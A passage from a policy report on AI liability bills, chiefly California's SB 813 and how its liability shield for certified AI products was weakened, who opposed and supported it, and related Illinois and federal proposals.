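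Wiener's votes are also evidence against a rivalry. He voted for AB 1018 and SB 7 in the Senate Judiciary Committee, for SB 7 again on the Senate floor, and for SB 947 in the Senate privacy committee. Most Democrats voted the same way, so this doesn't show that he worked for the bills, only that he didn't use these votes to oppose them.

No direct evidence supports either reading. The simplest explanation is that each group wrote bills about the injuries it knew best, and that labor groups could easily support SB 53 as well because it required nothing of their members and gave them seats on the body planning a public computing cluster. The labor bills contained nothing comparable for catastrophic-risk groups, which had few staff to spare for a long fight with California's employers.

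## Bills that would limit developers' liability, and who joined to oppose them

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the labor federation's two bills on automated firing, also wrote SB 813, which would have made AI companies much harder to sue. The bill invited developers to meet voluntary safety standards, and in a press release McNerney's office promised "certain legal protections" to those that did. Legislators removed the protections before Newsom signed the bill in September 2026.

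The original offer was a liability shield, and shields differ in how much they help a company in court. Immunity is the strongest and ends the victim's case however careless the company was. An affirmative defence can have the same effect, because a victim who proves every element of negligence still loses if the company proves one further fact. A rebuttable presumption is weaker because the court assumes that the company took care only until the victim produces evidence that it did not.

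### How SB 813 lost its shield

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In March McNerney replaced the whole text. The new version would require the attorney general to designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an affirmative defence to the victim's lawsuit, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

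The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 29 April, described this defence as "near total immunity". It also protected businesses that used a certified product. In the staff's example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the software developer.

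McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) summarises the May text as presuming that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care. Businesses using the product lost their protection. A victim could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

The new wording would have given developers very little extra protection. A victim who sues for negligence must already produce evidence of carelessness, and that evidence would usually have been enough to overcome the presumption.

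The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill that month. McNerney revived it in January 2026 without the presumption, but staff kept repeating an old cost estimate that mentioned it. The estimate still appears in the last Senate analysis, dated 22 September 2026, so a reader could easily think the signed law protects developers in this way.

In July the Assembly privacy committee added a clause on lawsuits, printed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) keeps it almost unchanged. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system under a standard identified in the act's procedures is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law does not require any company to hire an auditor, and failing to meet a standard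 does not by itself make a company liable.

| Version of SB 813 | What a certificate or audit did in court | Who could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeated the claim, except for intentional misconduct | Developers and businesses using the product |
| May 2025 | Created a presumption of reasonable care | Developers |
| January 2026 | No stated effect | Nobody in particular |
| July 2026 and signed law | Counts as evidence | Either side |

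Either side can use the final clause because it covers any audit performed to the standard, including one that found problems. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained that the law never defines "identified standards" and might lead courts to expect voluntary audits. The first complaint is fair, because earlier drafts set up a commission to write the standards, and legislators dropped it in August but kept the reference to standards. The agency that replaced the commission mainly sets criteria for the auditors.

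The versions would treat the water case from the start of this report differently if the developer had a certificate for its model when the gang attacked. Under the March 2025 text, the dialysis patient's family would lose even if the developer had been reckless in skipping its test. Under the May text, evidence of the skipped test would probably let the family overcome the presumption. Under the signed law, the developer can tell the jury about its audit, and the family can tell the jury about the skipped test. The bottling plant's position hardly changes, because even the first version covered only claims for injury and property damage, not lost business.

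### Why a shield might make victims better off

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, argued that expert bodies could update safety standards much faster than legislators. It described the plan as combining "legal risk mitigation" with incentives for business, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). A voluntary scheme needs some incentive because even a company that expects to pass an inspection may not want to pay for one.

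A better argument for a liability shield starts from the weakness of negligence law. People harmed by AI may struggle to prove causation, and nobody knows in advance which precautions a jury will consider reasonable. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore do little to make a developer careful.

Suppose a company's model has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $500 million of harm, or $10 million a year on average. If victims would recover their losses in one case out of five, whatever precautions the company had taken, the company would expect to pay $2 million a year in damages. A safety programme that cost $1.5 million a year and halved the risk would save the company only $1 million a year, so it would have no financial reason to adopt it. If the programme also earned a certificate that barred all lawsuits, the company would save the full $2 million and would adopt it.

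Victims as a group could gain too. Without the shield, they bear $8 million of the $10 million in average yearly harm. With it, they bear all the harm, but the total falls to $5 million. In this example, the shield leaves victims better off overall if certification reduces harm by more than 20 percent, the share of their losses they would otherwise have recovered.

People hurt in an accident that still happened would lose any chance of compensation. A liability shield could be fairer to them if it came with a fund. The federal Price-Anderson Act, for example, limits what nuclear plant operators can owe after an accident but makes them pay for insurance and contribute to a common pool for victims, while SB 813 had no similar requirements.

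### Certifiers that depend on their clients

The argument for a liability shield fails if certification does not make products much safer, and there was good reason to worry that it wouldn't under the March 2025 version of SB 813. The bill would have let developers choose among competing certifiers, so a strict certifier could lose business to a lenient one. California Senate Judiciary Committee staff warned of a "race to the bottom".

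The attorney general would have had few ways to prevent this. He would have had to designate at least one certifier and could not have changed its plan. Each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry, and the worst penalty for a bad one would have been losing its designation. Fathom told staff that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified to be certifiers, and that it was one of them.

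The signed law handles the conflict of interest better. Evaluators may accept payment at market rates from a company they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The company could still hire a different evaluator the following year. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed going further by paying evaluators through government grants or pooled funding, so that they would not depend on any one developer.

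Staff also argued that developers with immunity would stop looking for new dangers once certified. In the example above, a further precaution that cost $100,000 and prevented $1 million of harm would save the certified company nothing. A business using the product would have a reason not to look for problems, because it could lose its protection only if someone proved it had caused the harm on purpose.

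The Consumer Attorneys of California offered a simpler alternative, writing that courts could already treat compliance with a certifier's standards as evidence of care if the standards were good, and that injured people should not lose their rights because of poor ones. The final clause of SB 813 is very close to this position. However, it means an audit gives a developer no certainty, so the law creates a much weaker incentive to pay for one.

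### Who fought SB 813, and who later supported it

Seven organisations, three of them business groups, opposed SB 813 in April 2025, but they had little in common. CalChamber objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies, while TechNet wanted the state to rely on established standards organisations. In the passages that staff quoted, neither group objected to the bill's protection from lawsuits.

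The other four were the Consumer Attorneys, the Children's Advocacy Institute, TechEquity Action and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED). All four criticized the shield directly. The last three wrote in a joint letter that it would let a developer "recklessly cut corners" and still escape liability. They suggested that legislators require AI developers to accept regulation, as makers of other dangerous products must, instead of rewarding them for accepting it voluntarily.

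They also made a catastrophic-risk argument in their letter. They asked legislators to imagine a certified AI drone accidentally shooting down a passenger plane, in which case the drone's developer would owe the victims' families nothing. They listed "additional catastrophic risks" alongside scams, discrimination and sexual images of children as reasons to keep developers liable. When SB 1047 was before the Legislature, no present-harms group was on record making this argument for the bill's damages clause.

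The Consumer Attorneys opposed SB 813 because it would have taken away claims their clients already had. SB 1047 and SB 53 had only offered those clients no new right to sue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had joined the opponents by January 2026.

No union appears on any of these lists. The shield covered injury and property damage, so it probably would not have affected suits over lost wages or discrimination, and workers hurt on the job usually claim workers' compensation instead of suing their employer. The labor federation may also have been reluctant to oppose McNerney, who was carrying SB 7 for it that spring.

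Catastrophic-risk groups were also absent from both sides. Apart from Fathom, the only supporters in April 2025 were 21 individuals. Staff quoted a supporting letter from academics and civil-society experts, presumably those 21, and noted that the analysis had already quoted some of the signers on AI's risks. So at least a few people who took those risks seriously were willing to accept a liability shield in exchange for outside checks. In the Judiciary Committee, Senator Wiener voted for SB 813 with the amendment that weakened the shield.

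| Organisation | April 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 | 30 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Attorneys of California | Oppose | Oppose | Not listed | Not listed |
| Children's Advocacy Institute, TechEquity Action, CITED | Oppose | Oppose | Not listed | Not listed |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Not listed | Oppose | Not listed | Not listed |
| Oakland Privacy, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Transparency Coalition | Not listed | Not listed | Support | Not listed |
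| Alliance for Secure AI | Not listed | Not listed | Support | Not listed |
| Secure AI Project | Not listed | Not listed | Support if amended | Not listed |
| Encode | Not listed | Not listed | Support if amended | Support |
| Anthropic | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Support |
| CalChamber | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose unless amended | Not listed |
| TechNet | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose | Not listed |

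The January list probably includes some objections carried over from the 2025 text, since the presumption had already been removed. The August list has only four names, so it is poor evidence of who had changed their minds.

By July 2026, privacy, parents' and catastrophic-risk groups supported the same bill, which no longer limited anyone's liability. Encode wanted legislators as well as the governor to appoint members of the planned commission. Anthropic wanted qualified outsiders to "check the homework" of AI developers. Neither mentioned lawsuits in the passages that staff quoted.

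### Two bills in Illinois

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). The bill would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms". Fortune (2026) reported that these include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and more than $1 billion of property damage, and that the protection would apply even if the model had helped someone build a nuclear or biological weapon.

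The developer would have to meet two conditions: it must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and it must have published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

Under these terms, if a careless developer's model seriously injured 99 people, all of them could sue for negligence. If it seriously injured 100, they might have to prove recklessness, which normally means that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it. New York legislators had used nearly the same thresholds in the RAISE Act to decide which disasters a developer must try to prevent, but SB 3444 uses them to decide when a developer is no longer liable for negligence.

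The bill also required less in return than SB 813 had. Large developers already have to publish safety frameworks and reports under California's SB 53, so many of them could have gained the protection with little extra work. The reported conditions don't include an outside inspection. The argument that a shield rewards companies for taking new precautions is therefore much weaker for this bill. The bill's supporters could still argue that a shield would keep one enormous judgment from destroying a useful company over an honest mistake, but the victims would then bear the losses.

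OpenAI backed SB 3444. Anthropic opposed it, and its spokesman Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was an exaggeration, because developers that acted recklessly or caused smaller disasters could still have owed damages. In 2024 Anthropic had asked California to hold developers responsible for catastrophes, but in 2025 it supported SB 53 without mentioning that the bill left this out. Its opposition to SB 3444 suggests that it still wanted developers to face some liability for the worst outcomes, or at least did not want states to remove it.

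In April, SB 3444 was still in a Senate committee, with a deadline on the 24th. I found no record of a later vote, or any list of the consumer, labor or catastrophic-risk groups that opposed it.

Another Illinois bill, SB 315, became law in July 2026. It largely copies SB 53 but adds the annual independent audits that California legislators removed from their own bill. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, and it must assess the company's internal controls and describe any serious failure to follow the law. State officials can read the full report, and the public gets a summary.

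In a negligence case, a developer could use a good audit report to support its claim that it had been careful, while a bad report would show the victim's lawyer where to look for evidence of carelessness. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's terms in detail but mentioned no protection from lawsuits for companies that pass an audit.

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315, which weakens the claim that developers will accept outside audits only in exchange for protection from liability. OpenAI may have decided that audits were inevitable, but in that case legislators had even less reason to offer it protection.

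### The fight over state laws in Congress

In May 2025, the House passed its version of a plan to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. It would have let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws, including rules on civil liability, as long as those laws treated AI like other systems that do comparable work. Ordinary negligence law would probably have survived, but states could not have enforced a statute that made only frontier developers liable. Many state rules on chatbots and automated decisions would also have been at risk.

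Groups on both sides of the AI debate therefore had their own bills to protect. The campaign behind Encode's five open letters was much broader than the one against SB 813's shield. But Encode's totals for organisations and parents don't show how many catastrophic-risk groups signed, or whether any signatory was thinking about compensation for victims. The signatories had other good reasons to oppose the plan.

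In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which borrowed SB 813's idea of independent evaluators. A federal center would license the evaluators, and large frontier developers would have to hire one to check their compliance twice a year. The center could refer violations to the attorney general. California committee staff described no defence in court for companies that pass these checks. Legislators could add one later, and the first version of SB 813 shows that a single clause can greatly change a bill's effect.

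### Was existing liability easier to defend?

The threat of losing existing claims led present-harms groups to discuss liability. Four of them explained in writing why AI developers should pay for the harm they cause, whereas those that supported SB 1047 left no such explanation of its damages clause. Defending existing law was also simpler than writing a new rule, because the opponents of SB 813 did not have to agree on a computing threshold, a standard of care or who should enforce it.

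They also had their own members and clients to protect, because SB 813 covered every AI product, not only frontier models. Staff pointed out that if a certified chatbot encouraged someone to commit suicide, the shield could block the family's lawsuit, even under a separate bill meant to let such families sue. That example mattered directly to the Children's Advocacy Institute. SB 3444 would have affected far fewer of these groups' clients because it applied only to mass-casualty events and other very large disasters. Catastrophic-risk groups had more reason to fight it.

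Even so, no catastrophic-risk group registered against the March 2025 version of SB 813, which threatened the claims of people hurt by chatbots as well as those of people hurt in catastrophes. These groups may have been too busy with SB 53 and the fight in Congress. They may also have seen some value in accepting a liability shield that might bring the outside checks on dangerous models they had wanted for years. An organisation that expects victims of the largest disasters to recover very little in court gives up less by accepting a shield than a lawyer for injured people, whose clients would lose claims they can bring now.
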